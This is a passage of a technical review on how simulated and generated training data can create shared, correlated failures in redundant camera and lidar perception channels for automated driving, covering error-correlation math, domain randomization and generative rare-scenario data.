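# Simulated and generated training data in redundant learned systems: added diversity or shared faults

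## Redundant channels and where synthetic data enters them

Redundancy means giving one safety function to two or more parts of a system, so that one part can succeed where another fails. In automated driving, those parts are often neural networks that developers train on both road recordings and software-generated scenes. Suppose a car uses two networks to detect pedestrians. One searches camera images, and the other searches the 3D point cloud from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The car brakes if either network detects someone. Suppose also that both networks were trained partly on scenes from one simulator, in which every pedestrian is an upright adult. Those scenes contain no crouching children, so unless the road recordings make up for the gap, both networks may miss the same child.

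The camera network and the lidar network are two channels, which are parallel paths that perform the same safety function, each with its own sensor or model. Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, puts cameras in one perception subsystem and radar and lidar in the other. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, each subsystem must sense everything around the car and build a full model of it, whereas in many other designs each sensor contributes part of a single model. The company argues that the chance of missing a critical object is then the product of the two subsystems' chances, and that tens of thousands of hours of validation data can replace hundreds of millions. The chances can be multiplied this way only if the subsystems fail independently. Mobileye bases its case for independence on the difference between the sensors, but two channels can also fail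 together because of their training data.

Safety engineers call the failure of two or more channels from one shared cause a common-cause failure; Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, a glossary of the car industry's functional-safety standard, defines it almost identically. The familiar causes are physical or lie in the software between sensor and network. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists calibration faults that shift the sensors' measurements against each other while every sensor still appears to work normally. Channels that share a training source can fail together without any component breaking. In *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024) distinguish faults, such as a flipped memory bit, from insufficiencies, such as a perception system that works as built but overlooks a pedestrian.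 They found that insufficiencies caused five times as many disengagements as faults did in California's 2021 reports, where a disengagement is the moment when automated driving ends and a human takes over. A spare copy of the same component would repeat most insufficiencies, so designers want channels that differ.

### How software makes training data

Synthetic data is training data that comes from a simulator or a generative model rather than from a sensor in the world. It can help with two problems in recorded data: slow labelling and too few examples of some objects. Hurl, Czarnecki and Waslander (2019), in *Precise Synthetic Image and LiDAR (PreSIL) Dataset for Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, cite an average of 114 seconds of human work to label one object in 3D. They also count 28,742 cars in the training data of KITTI, a widely used collection of recorded driving scenes, but only 4,487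 pedestrians and 1,627 cyclists. Software that places the objects itself can also record what and where they are, so labelling takes almost no human work, and a developer can add as many cyclists as she likes.

A simulator computes sensor data from hand-built 3D scenes and programmed physics. The work discussed here most often uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. *RealDriveSim* (Jadon, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps in a commercial simulator. A script first places cars and people in a virtual world and moves them. A rendering engine then computes what each sensor would record under the chosen light and weather, and a labeling engine writes out the correct answers. The sensor models have to be made imperfect on purpose, because real cameras and lidars have noise, limited resolution and lost returns. *From Procedural Generation to Determinism* (2020), by the simulation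 vendor Applied Intuition, describes this as "taking something perfect and making it worse in very intentional ways."

RealDriveSim contains 133,780 frames from ten virtual maps, with images from one camera and point clouds from two lidars covering the same scenes. The same virtual pedestrian, with the same body shape and walk, therefore appears in both the images and the point clouds. If a team trains its camera channel on the images and its lidar channel on the point clouds, the training data for both channels comes from the same source.

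A generative model is a neural network that learns from examples to produce images, video or other sensor data. Most used for driving are diffusion models. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how they work. An encoder compresses an image into a smaller code. During training, developers add noise to that code in steps, and the network learns to predict the noise. To make a new image, the network starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, then a decoder turns the result into an image. Text or a map of the scene can guide the noise removal so that a car appears where the developer wants it.

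A world model is a generative model that predicts how a scene develops, often in response to actions. *X-World* (2026), for example, takes a few moments of video from several cameras and a planned series of driving actions, and predicts the video those cameras would record if the car carried out the plan. Such models now produce lidar data as well. *HelloWorld* (2026) generates seven synchronized camera views and has an added branch for lidar. Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis, has presented a world model that outputs camera and lidar data for events as rare as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Waymo presents the model as a way to run simulations for its driving system and does not claim that separate perception channels learn from it. But a learned model that generates data for both sensors could be a shared source for such channels, just as a hand-built simulator could.

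A model trained on synthetic data from any source usually performs worse on real data than a model trained on real data. This difference is called the sim-to-real gap. Jadon and colleagues measured it for a network that assigns every lidar point to a class such as road, car or person. They scored the network on real recordings by the overlap between predicted and true classes, where 100 is perfect. It scored 60.3 when trained on real data and 28.2 when trained only on RealDriveSim. The score fell from 95.7 to 82.8 for cars and from 63.4 to 20.3 for people. The pedestrian in the opening case therefore belongs to one of the classes whose scores fell most. These results cover only one channel, so they don't show whether a second channel would fail on the same people.

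### Pre-training, mixing and filling a gap

Few developers would deploy a network on the road after training it only on synthetic data. They combine synthetic and real data in three ways, and each affects redundancy differently.

In pre-training, the network learns from synthetic data first and is then fine-tuned, or trained further, on real data. *Manual-Label Free 3D Detection via An Open-Source Simulator* (2020) reports that replacing real data with CARLA data lowered a lidar detector's score from 77.33% to 47.42% in the worst case. After pre-training on CARLA data, the detector needed only a tenth of the real labels to perform comparably to one trained on all of them. *Synth It Like KITTI* (Marcus, Vogel and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports results close to its real-data baseline with a small portion of real data, and slightly above it with the full set.

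Zeng and colleagues object to many results of this type because pre-training followed by fine-tuning often gives the network twice as many passes through its data as the baseline gets. When they doubled the passes of a camera-based detector trained only on real data, it reached a mean average precision (a standard detection score, higher is better) of 38.4, while detectors that also used data from five earlier generative models scored between 35.4 and 38.1, so the advantage had come from the longer training. This objection does not refute the results for cases where real labels are scarce, which is where pre-training is most clearly useful.

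Mixing puts real and synthetic samples into one training set. *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training* (2026) describes a simple version that keeps all N₀ real samples, adds B synthetic samples from a much larger pool, and trains on the combined N₀ + B samples. The method selects the synthetic samples based on how well the resulting driving model performs in simulated tests, so simulation both supplies these samples and determines which ones are kept.

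The third, narrower use is generating scenes to fill a known coverage gap, a kind of situation that occurs in deployment but is rare or absent in the training data. Zeng and colleagues built a tool for this purpose that inserts chosen 3D objects at chosen positions into real driving videos. Adding 420 edited samples to 28,130 real ones raised the detector's score from 34.5 to 36.1. When training ran twice as long, the gain shrank (38.7 against 38.4) but did not disappear, as the gain from the earlier generators had.

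For two channels that share one source of synthetic data, these uses probably carry different risks. After synthetic pre-training, the real data comes last and can correct the simulator's errors. In a mixture, the channels see real pedestrians as well as synthetic ones. But synthetic scenes that fill a known gap in the road data may be nearly all that either channel learns about that situation, so errors in them are the least likely to be corrected. This is an inference from the order and proportion of the data, since none of these experiments trained two channels and compared their misses.

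### Why more data from the same source does not help

Some errors in synthetic data are random and average out over a large dataset. Suppose a simulator produces cars whose length is the true length plus a random deviation that differs from car to car. Over n cars, the average deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If every car is also too short by a fixed amount b, the average length approaches the true length minus b as n grows, so more data does not remove this second error. It is systematic, meaning that it recurs in every scene where its cause is present.

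*Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (Chen and Kuo, 2026) reports several errors of this sort in two CARLA-based digital twins, which are simulated copies of road intersections in Hannover and Los Angeles. Each twin comes with 9,000 labeled lidar frames. In the Hannover twin, the visible part of a car measured 3.4 by 1.4 meters, compared with 4.0 by 1.8 in the real recordings, and simulated cars had about half as many lidar points as real ones at the same distance. Trucks in the Los Angeles twin had a median length of 5.2 meters, compared with 7.8 for real ones. Neither twin contained any walking pedestrians. Generating more frames from the same twins would have repeated these errors.

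Changing the source did help. Chen and Kuo rescaled the objects to real size, gave them more points and trained their detectors further on the corrected frames. On real frames from Hannover, three detectors that had scored between 0.557 and 0.570 in average precision for cars each gained about 0.07. Chen and Kuo also built artificial pedestrians, as did a competing entry in the same contest, *Coordinate Frame Recovery, Per Class NMS and Null Return Modelling* (2026). Both found too few vulnerable road users in the data that the organizers had released. The two groups had inherited the same omission from that dataset, and each had to notice it before they could repair it.

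Whether such an error reaches both channels depends on where in the simulator it originates. A pedestrian missing from the virtual scene is missing for every sensor, but an error in one sensor's model may affect only that sensor. Hurl and colleagues describe an example from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which several groups have used as a source of driving data. The game's ray-tracing function, which earlier work had used to imitate a lidar, represents people as cylinders and misses some vehicles beyond about 30 meters, while the game's images show both in full detail. A lidar channel trained on those rays would learn that people are cylinders, but a camera channel trained on the images would not, and could still detect a person whom the lidar channel missed. A camera channel trained on the twins Chen and Kuo used would probably have had the same trouble with pedestrians as their lidar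 channel, but they worked only with lidar, so this was not measured.

Engineers call these systematic failures. According to Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, only a change to the design, the process or the function removes them, and basic redundancy cannot prevent them because both redundant elements would behave in the same faulty way. Two different sensors are less likely to share such a failure than two identical parts, but how much less likely has to be quantified.

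### The probability that both channels fail

Suppose each channel misses a pedestrian with probability p, and the car fails to brake only if both miss. For every test scene, write 1 for a channel that fails and 0 for one that succeeds. Each of these two variables has variance p(1 − p), and their covariance is the probability that both fail minus p². The error correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the variance: 0 if the failures are independent, 1 if the channels always fail together. Rearranged, this gives

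P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

The first term is the product that Mobileye's argument relies on, and the second is the amount added by dependence between the channels. With p = 0.01, the values are as follows.

| Error correlation ρ | Both channels fail | Chance that the second fails when the first has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.01 | about 2 in 10,000 | about 2% |
| 0.1 | about 1.1 in 1,000 | about 11% |
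| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100% |

A correlation of 0.1, which most fields would call weak, makes joint failure eleven times as frequent here. This multiple grows as the channels improve, because p² shrinks faster than ρp. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues for pairing a camera channel with a radar and lidar channel, each with a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵, roughly its figure for a human driver's chance of a crash. If the channels are independent, both fail with probability 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. At ρ = 0.01 the formula gives about 2 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times as much. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, derive the same relation in approximate form and conclude that redundancy delivers its full benefit only if ρ is about as small as p. They measured correlations far above that between image classifiers on small benchmarks.

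Synthetic data can change both p and ρ, and can move them in opposite directions. In an invented example, two channels with p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.01 fail together about 2.0 times in 10,000. Training on scenes from a shared simulator then halves each channel's failure rate to 0.005. If ρ stays at 0.01, joint failures drop to about 0.7 in 10,000. If the channels also learn the simulator's errors and ρ rises to 0.1, joint failures rise to about 5.2 in 10,000, even though tests of each channel alone show half as many failures as before. Developers routinely publish how p changes, but measurements of ρ for two channels trained on one simulator are scarce. Predicting whether synthetic data will reduce or increase joint failures therefore depends largely on what is known about the errors of its source.

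## Domain randomization: what it varies and what it leaves fixed

A network learns a simulator's errors because they recur in scene after scene. Developers try to prevent this by changing the simulator's settings at random for every scene, a method known as domain randomization. If the color of the cars, the height of the sun and the position of the camera differ in each training image, the network has to rely on what stays the same across the images, and developers hope that this also stays the same on a real road. The method can remove some of the errors that two channels would otherwise share, depending on what the simulator lets developers vary.

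### The procedure and its objective

The developer first chooses which parameters to vary and sets a range for each. *Sim-to-Real Fruit Detection Using Synthetic Data* (2026) has a typical list: the intensity, direction and color temperature of the light, the position and rotation of the fruit, the number of fruits, how much they overlap, and small shifts of the camera. It kept the same ranges across its experiments, along with the same random seed, the number that determines which values a random generator produces. For each image, the software draws a value for every parameter, builds the scene, renders it and writes out the labels. Training then proceeds as it would with recorded images.

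Write ξ for the drawn values, p for the distribution they come from, g(ξ) for the image that the simulator computes from them, and y(ξ) for the correct answer. Training looks for the network weights θ that minimize

L(θ) = E[ ℓ( f_θ(g(ξ)), y(ξ) ) ], with ξ drawn from p,

where f_θ is the network and ℓ measures how wrong its answer is. This is the average loss over all the scenes that the ranges allow. The developer sets p, but g, the code that turns settings into an image, is the same in every term of the average. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, describes randomization as a way to keep the learner from overfitting to individual versions of a simulation. Nothing in the objective keeps it from overfitting to g.

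### From blocks on a table to cars on a road

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to locate eight geometric objects, such as a cone and a cube, on a table from a single camera image. The simulated training images did not look like photographs. Every surface had a random color, a gradient between two colors or a checker pattern. Up to ten other objects served as distractors on the table, the lights varied, and the camera's position varied within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimeters. They hypothesized that, with enough variation in training, real images would be just one more variation to the network.

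On 480 real webcam images, the networks located the objects with an average error of about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. Some networks started from weights learned on ordinary photographs, but this made little difference when there were enough simulated training images. A robot that used two of the detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

Tobin and colleagues then removed the random factors one at a time. Training without distractors raised the average error on cluttered real tables from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Using a fixed camera raised the error for objects alone on the table from 1.3 to 2.0 cm, and leaving out image noise had almost no effect. Accuracy fell clearly when the training images contained fewer than 1,000 different textures.

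Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018) applied the method to car detection in *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*. Their software placed a random number of cars, chosen from 36 models of sedans and hatchbacks, at random positions in an empty scene. It added "flying distractors" such as cones, spheres and trees, and covered both the cars and the distractors with random photographs as textures. It then lit the scene with one to twelve lights and used another random photograph as the background. For comparison, the group trained the same detectors on Virtual KITTI, a synthetic dataset built to re-create KITTI's scenes as closely as possible.

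On 500 real KITTI images, the best detector reached an average precision of 78.1 after training on the random images and 79.7 after training on Virtual KITTI. Two other detectors did better with the random images (71.5 against 64.6, and 46.3 against 36.1). Fine-tuning the best detector on 6,000 real images raised its score to 98.5, 2.1% better than training on real images alone. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the group stopped training when the score on the test images levelled off and reported the best result. The test also left out small cars and cars cut off by the edge of the image.

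In a separate run that scored 73.7 with everything randomized, keeping the lighting fixed lowered the score to 67.6, and leaving out the random textures on the cars lowered it to 69.0. Removing the distractors lowered the score by only about 1%. Tremblay and colleagues suspected that their procedure also lacked structure that no setting could add, because the cars floated at random and the network never saw the regular arrangement of parked cars along a street.

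Much of the same group addressed this in a follow-up. Prakash, Boochoon and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Domain Randomization*, had the software first pick one of about 20 scenarios s, such as a suburban four-lane road with a sidewalk. It then drew general settings **g** such as the sun and the bends of the road, then the lanes and sidewalks c, and finally the objects o that belonged on them. Cars went onto lanes, pedestrians onto sidewalks and houses beside the road. The probability of a scene is therefore a chain,

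p(s) · p(**g** | s) · ∏ p(cᵢ | **g**) · ∏ p(oⱼ | cᵢ),

whereas plain randomization places objects without regard to any road. The group trained one type of detector on four datasets and tested it on 1,500 real KITTI images. The "hard" test adds small and heavily hidden cars, which a network can often recognize only from their surroundings.

| Training data | Images | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
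| Plain randomization | 25,000 | 56.8 | 23.9 |
| Structured randomization | 25,000 | 69.6 | 52.5 |
| Real images from another dataset (BDD100K) | 70,000 | 59.7 | 45.6 |
| Real KITTI images | 6,000 | 85.1 | 88.8 |

The scores for plain randomization are lower than in the earlier experiment partly because a detected box had to overlap the true one by 0.7 instead of 0.5. Detectors trained on structured scenes scored higher than those trained on real images recorded elsewhere, but far lower than those trained on real KITTI images. Detectors trained on structured scenes and then fine-tuned on real KITTI images always scored higher than those trained on the same real images alone, and the gain was largest when there were few real images.

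Lighting had been the most important factor in the earlier work, but here fixing the color saturation hurt performance the most. The surroundings also mattered, and training only on rural scenes lowered the score on the hard test to 46.0. A developer therefore can't assume that the parameters worth varying in one simulator will be the same in another.

### Widening the ranges automatically

Setting the ranges by hand is laborious, and it is hard to know how wide to make them. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), from OpenAI, automated the choice. Each parameter starts with a single value instead of a range. The algorithm repeatedly picks one parameter, sets it to the current upper or lower limit of its range, draws the others at random and tests the model in that environment. After enough tests at one limit, it averages the model's performance. If the average is above an upper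 threshold, the limit moves outward by a fixed step, and if it is below a lower threshold, the limit moves inward.

In the project, a network trained without randomization to estimate the cube's orientation from camera images was off by about 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. With randomization, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees. On the simpler task of estimating a plain block's orientation, automatically chosen randomization ranges were only slightly better than manually chosen ones (5.1 degrees against 5.2).

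The difference was larger for the network that controlled the hand. After the same training time, the network trained with automatic ranges averaged 13.3 successful block rotations in a row on the real robot, compared with 2.7 for the one trained with manual ranges. Each network had only ten real trials, and the manual ranges came from an earlier version of the hardware. In simulation, the network with manual ranges had scored slightly higher, at 42.5 rotations against 40.5, so the simulator score was a poor guide to which network would work better on the real robot.

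Gradual widening is still in use. During training, *Solving a Giant Rubik's Cube with a Quadruped Robot* (2026) slowly expands the ranges of the robot's starting pose, its joint offsets and the friction between the cube's layers. In the OpenAI version, the tests that decide whether to widen a range all run in the simulator, so they can't reveal an effect the simulator lacks.

### When theory predicts that transfer will work

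Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, studied the method mathematically for networks that choose actions. They treat a simulator as a set of environments, one for each combination of settings, and assume that the real environment is a member of this set. They measure the sim-to-real gap as the reward that the best possible policy would earn in the real environment, minus what the trained policy earns there. For M possible environments and a task of H steps, they prove that the gap is at most of the order

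D · √(M³ H log(MH)),

where D limits how long it takes to get from any state to any other. The gap grows roughly with the square root of H, so the loss per step shrinks as the task gets longer. The policy needs a memory for this, because it has to work out from its own experience which environment it is in.

A detector that sees one image at a time has no such memory, but one step in the proof also applies to it. If its average loss over all sampled scenes is ε, no loss is negative, and a fraction ν of the scenes closely resemble real conditions, then its average loss on those scenes is at most ε/ν. A higher loss there would push the overall average above ε. If a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians over all samples and 10% of the samples resemble the real road, it misses at most 1% in those samples. If only 1% of the samples do, the limit is 10%. Very wide ranges can therefore weaken the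 guarantee by making realistic scenes rare, and if ν is zero, there is no guarantee. For infinitely many environments, Chen and colleagues likewise require a positive probability of drawing one close to reality, and they construct cases without it in which the gap grows in proportion to H, the fastest possible rate.

Real recordings can help choose the distribution of settings. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyze a method that selects the distribution under which the recorded data is most probable. They prove that the chosen distribution converges on the true settings as the number of recordings grows. The proof again assumes that some combination of settings matches the real system, and also that the simulator could have produced everything in the recordings.

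Practitioners often make the same assumption informally. According to *Reading the Table* (2026), a paper on a robot that recognizes playing cards, sufficiently randomized data "should theoretically cover the properties of the real domain." *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a review, finds that adding variation often improves transfer more than adding visual realism. But this finding concerns average performance on the test sets that researchers happened to use. It doesn't establish that the simulator can produce the full range of real-world conditions.

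### What every sample has in common

Tobin and colleagues listed physical effects that simulators of the time did not model, including bending parts, wear, fluid flow and gear backlash (the slack between gear teeth). Two years later, the Rubik's cube team wrote its own code to simulate motor backlash and the delay between a command and the movement, then randomized the code's parameters. An omitted effect can be varied like this only after someone has noticed it and programmed it, and until then it is missing from every sample.

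*The Power of Light* (2026) proposes physically based indirect illumination, meaning light that reaches an object via other surfaces, to improve transfer from synthetic to real images. If a renderer computes only direct light, a red wall will never tint the car beside it, however much a developer varies the position and brightness of the lamps.

The same is true of the stock of 3D models and the rules for placing them. Prakash and colleagues used 20 pedestrian models, so a million of their scenes would still contain only 20 body shapes unless the software also altered the bodies. Their results also suggest that extra samples do little to make up for a missing rule. With plain randomization, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 images raised the score on the hard KITTI test from 20.6 to 25.6, while 1,000 structured images produced a score of 43.7. Placement does not explain the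 whole difference, because the structured scenes also had more realistic surfaces and surroundings.

Suppose two channels learn from the same simulator with different random seeds. They see different values of ξ, but the same g computes all their data. Using different randomization ranges changes p but not g. Different network designs may not add much diversity either. *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026) trained three families of detectors on 4,000 synthetic images of industrial objects and tested them on 508 real ones. Among the larger networks, the three families reached similar scores. This suggests that the data limited performance more than the design did, though it doesn't prove that the networks missed the same objects.

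In an invented example, a simulator varies the height of the sun and the pedestrian's clothing and distance. It has no code for spray, the water that tires throw up from a wet road, which can hide a person from both a camera and a lidar. The camera channel learns from 100,000 scenes and the lidar channel from 100,000 others, generated with a different seed and a wider range of distances, but neither set includes spray.

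Suppose that spray is present in 1% of real encounters with pedestrians, that each channel misses 40% of pedestrians when there is spray, and that the two channels' misses are independent apart from this shared effect. When there is no spray, each channel misses 2% of pedestrians if trained with narrow ranges and 0.5% if trained with wide ranges.

| Ranges in training | One channel misses | Both miss | Error correlation ρ |
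|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 2.4% | 20 in 10,000 | 0.06 |
| Wide | 0.9% | 16 in 10,000 | 0.17 |

Wider ranges reduce each channel's misses by 62% but joint misses by only 19%, because they remove ordinary misses, which the channels seldom shared, and leave the misses in spray, which the channels often share. Testing each channel alone would again not show this difference, and none of the experiments described here measured joint misses.

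### Cues that a network can learn to ignore

A defender of domain randomization can reply that a simulator need not reproduce every real effect, because errors in a cue do little harm if the network stops relying on it. Tobin and colleagues gave their objects random colors, which left only shape and size to identify the target, and their detectors could then find it next to other objects of the same color. Errors in the simulated colors would hardly have mattered. Using a cue that varies independently of the correct answer does not reduce the average loss, so training does not favor it.

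Domain randomization works for artifacts that the developer can vary independently of the answer, such as wrong textures, lighting, backgrounds or camera noise. It can also work for a wrong constant if the range includes the true value. Chen and Kuo found that the simulated cars in the Hannover twin were too short and too narrow, but randomly scaling them by a factor between 0.8 and 1.3 would have included the real dimensions.

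Artifacts that appear only on the objects of interest are harder to deal with. When software pastes computer-drawn cars onto photographs, a network can find the cars by looking for anything computer-drawn. Tremblay and colleagues added flying distractors for other reasons, but these may have weakened the shortcut because they were computer-drawn too. Prakash and colleagues mention that Dwibedi and others had earlier varied how they blended the edges of pasted objects into the background, so that the detector would depend less on those edges. Both remedies require a developer to suspect the artifact. If nobody does, it marks the object in every sample, and more samples make it a more reliable cue. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* suggests that adding a few real images may help so much because they correct shortcuts the network has learned from synthetic artifacts.

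Ignoring a cue doesn't help when the simulator lacks the object. A network that has learned to disregard clothing still has no examples of a crouching child. Nor does it help when a missing effect destroys cues the network still needs, as spray does when it hides a person's outline. Substitutes for the missing effect may help. Distractors that cover part of an object teach a network to cope with partly hidden objects, and some of this may carry over to spray. The Rubik's cube project used random neural networks to disturb its simulation, to try to capture physical effects that nobody had modeled. How well a substitute works depends on how closely the real effect resembles it, and a developer can measure how well it works only with real data in which the effect occurs.

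Learning to ignore cues may also make redundant channels more likely to share errors. A camera can use color and texture, which a lidar largely can't. If randomization trains the camera channel to ignore both, that channel has to rely more on shape, as the lidar channel already does. The two could plausibly then agree more often on unusual shapes, including when both are wrong. A person bent over a stroller or wrapped in a blanket could be difficult for both, even if the colors in the camera image would have revealed the person.

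## Generating rare scenarios to fill coverage gaps

Domain randomization varies what a simulator already contains, so it can't supply a kind of truck that nobody has modeled. If developers know which situation is missing, they can generate it directly. Recent generative models need little input to do this, sometimes a single photograph. The new scenes can lower the failure rate of every channel that trains on them, but they don't by themselves make the channels fail on different scenes.

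### From a known gap to new training data

The work begins with naming the missing situation. Road recordings lack countless situations, most of which matter little, so developers have to rank them. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, propose a score for each scenario s:

V(s) = w₁R(s) + w₂U(s | θ) + w₃D(s).

R is the physical risk, U is how uncertain the current model θ is about the scenario, D is how far the scenario lies from the existing training data, and the three w's are weights. The score changes during training because U falls once the model has learned the scenario. The score also refers to only one model, but a team with two redundant channels would probably care most about scenarios that are difficult for both.

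The developer then describes the situation with parameters such as an object's position and size, with text, or with an example image or clip. The method in *One Image is All You Need* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2026) starts from one photograph. A vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text, lists the objects, the camera's viewpoint and the parts of the scene that may change. A language model writes variants with different weather, light or surroundings, and a diffusion model generates an image of each variant, using the photograph as a guide. For a dataset of roadworks, the group generated 100 images of police officers to add to the 69 real training images that contained one. Grounding DINO labeled the new images automatically. If several channels are trained on such labels, they all learn from the same labeling errors.

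Generated scenes need filtering before they are used for retraining. In their survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, Zeng and Dong (2026) warn that unfiltered scenes can introduce artifacts and bias the driving model. They want scenes to be feasible, correctly labeled, and consistent with traffic rules and sensor physics. They also note that the field has no standard way to measure how much of the range of rare scenarios a synthetic dataset covers.

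The retrained model should then be tested on real recordings of the situation that were not used to train it or the generator. These recordings are scarce for the same reason that the gap exists. One dataset in *One Image is All You Need* shows obstacles on lakes, rivers and coastal waters, and its validation set has only four images with animals and three with floats. With so few images, a single one can change the score for a class considerably.

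### New appearance, new objects and new behavior

Generated scenes can help different parts of a driving system, depending on what they add. Some change how familiar things look, for example by placing them on a snow-covered road or in another city. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) tested whether generated scenes could replace recordings from a region missing from the training data. A camera-based detector trained on real recordings from elsewhere reached a mean average precision of 39.98, and adding generated scenes raised this to 51.02. Training on real recordings from the missing region alone gave 48.83.

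A new object, such as an elephant in Waymo's world model, changes both the camera image and the lidar points. New behavior means that an ordinary road user does something unusual. For example, the digital-twin project also edited one reconstructed clip so that a car that had been driving normally overtakes and stops. A single-frame detector gains little from such a clip because the car looks like any other, but a network that predicts movements or plans a route could gain much more.

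The available tools also influence which gaps developers fill. For *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026), annotators listed about 80 types of rare situation from their own driving experience. They dropped those that were hard to build in their simulator, especially visual ones such as potholes, small debris and snow. For each of the roughly 50 remaining types, they wrote instructions for one to five road users, ran the scene and revised the instructions until the behavior looked right. They placed each type in three to eight real traffic scenes, which produced over 230 scenarios, but training a perception channel on these would not teach it to recognize potholes.

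### A truck hidden behind its load

In *M4World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a new object, a truck hauling large trees. From behind, the branches hide almost the whole truck. The group's hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings included fewer than five clips of such trucks.

M4World is a world model that generates synchronized video from several cameras together with lidar scans. Users can specify a 3D box, a class, a reference image and a text description for each object. After training on about 40,000 ordinary clips, the model still could not draw rare objects reliably, so its developers adapted it separately for each rare case. Half of the adaptation data came from the few rare clips and half from ordinary driving. To preserve the model's control over position, weather and light, they froze the original weights and trained only small added sets of weights for a few hundred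 steps.

The adapted model generated 500 ten-second clips of tree-hauling trucks. The group added these to 50,000 real clips and trained a detector that places objects on a top-down map. The baseline was the same type of detector trained on the real clips alone.

| Training data | Tree-hauling trucks found (99 boxes) | Mean average precision on the regular test set |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real clips | 1.0% | 66.7% |
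| The same clips and 500 generated ones | 69.7% | 66.8% |

The detector went from finding one box to finding 69, with synthetic clips making up only 1% of its training data. Its score on ordinary cases did not fall. False alarms also lower that score, so the detector had probably not started to report a truck wherever it saw foliage.

This is good evidence that the generated clips taught the detector something it had lacked, but all 99 boxes could come from one truck in a single ten-second clip, because the group's clips run at ten frames per second. Cheng and colleagues don't report how many different trucks the test set contains, or whether they also used its clips to adapt the world model. If they did, the detector had in effect trained on variants of the test trucks, and it might find fewer than 69.7% of trucks that are new to it. A gain on real trucks that were in neither network's training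 data would be much stronger evidence that the gap is filled. A comparison with a detector trained on the few real clips repeated many times would also help, because it would show how much the generated variety contributed.

In a separate test on ordinary scenes, the group used a vision-language model to judge M4World's output. When a reference image specified an object, the judge accepted the generated object as the same one in 62.7% of cases, compared with 87.0% for real video. Developers could use the same questions to filter clips before training, but a judge that rejects 13% of real objects would also discard some good samples, perhaps especially the most unusual ones.

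### Rare events filmed by one camera

Some rare events are missing from training data even though someone has filmed them. Dashcams record animals on the road and odd construction zones, but they usually film only the view ahead, and many driving models need several views. In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) generate the missing views. Their software uses the front video to estimate the car's path and the distance of each pixel. It then projects the visible pixels into the other cameras' views, and a video diffusion model fills in what the front camera did not capture. The footage of the event ahead is therefore real, and only the side and rear views are synthetic.

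The group used the results to fine-tune Alpamayo R1, a model that turns camera images into a planned path. They tested it in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes in 3D and renders new camera images after each action the car takes. This makes the test closed-loop, meaning that the model's mistakes affect the situations it faces next. The table gives AlpaSim's driving score, where higher is better, and the share of cases with a collision.

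| Data for fine-tuning | Average score | Collisions | Score at complex intersections | Score with uncommon vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% | 0.457 | 0.575 |
| 10,000 ordinary trajectories | 0.716 | 11.1% | 0.659 | 0.733 |
| The same and rare events with generated side views | 0.748 | 0.0% | 0.747 | 0.717 |
| The same and rare events with recorded side views | 0.764 | 0.0% | 0.743 | 0.758 |

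Fine-tuning on ordinary trajectories alone accounts for 85% of the rise from 0.534 to 0.748 that Liu and colleagues emphasize. It brings the score to 0.716, which is the fair baseline for the generated data. The generated data added 0.032 to that baseline, about two thirds of what the recorded side views added. All of the 0.032 gain came from complex intersections, while the scores for cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones each fell slightly.

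The collision figures are based on few cases. The group describes 53 test events, but its percentages fit a total of about 18 per condition, where 11.1% is two cases and 5.6% is one. On that reading, collisions fell from two to zero with the generated data. If the data had no effect and two collisions occurred at random among the 36 cases, both would be in the baseline condition about a quarter of the time. Zero collisions in 18 cases is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%.

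Adding more data on rare events did not always help. The group next added events from a Waymo dataset, again with generated side views. The scores for cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones rose, but the score at complex intersections fell from 0.747 to 0.699 and one collision returned. The group attributes the decline to differences in the kinds of intersections in each source. The earlier NVIDIA data contained 62 examples of workers or police officers directing traffic, and the Waymo data contained none. Both sources contained "complex intersections", a category broad enough that it can hide such differences.

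All of these scores come from rendered images, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over from AlpaSim to real roads. A model could get better at recognizing reconstructed traffic cones without improving as much on real ones. There is some evidence against this. A diffusion model produced the side views for training, whereas AlpaSim renders its images from 3D reconstructions, so the model can't have gained simply by learning one program's artifacts that then reappeared in the test. Training with recorded side views also led to a similar score. Still, only tests on real recordings or real drives with the same kinds of events could settle the question. Liu and colleagues also report no separate test on ordinary driving, so the effect there is unknown, although the ordinary trajectories stayed in the training data.

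### When guidance produces a few strange cases

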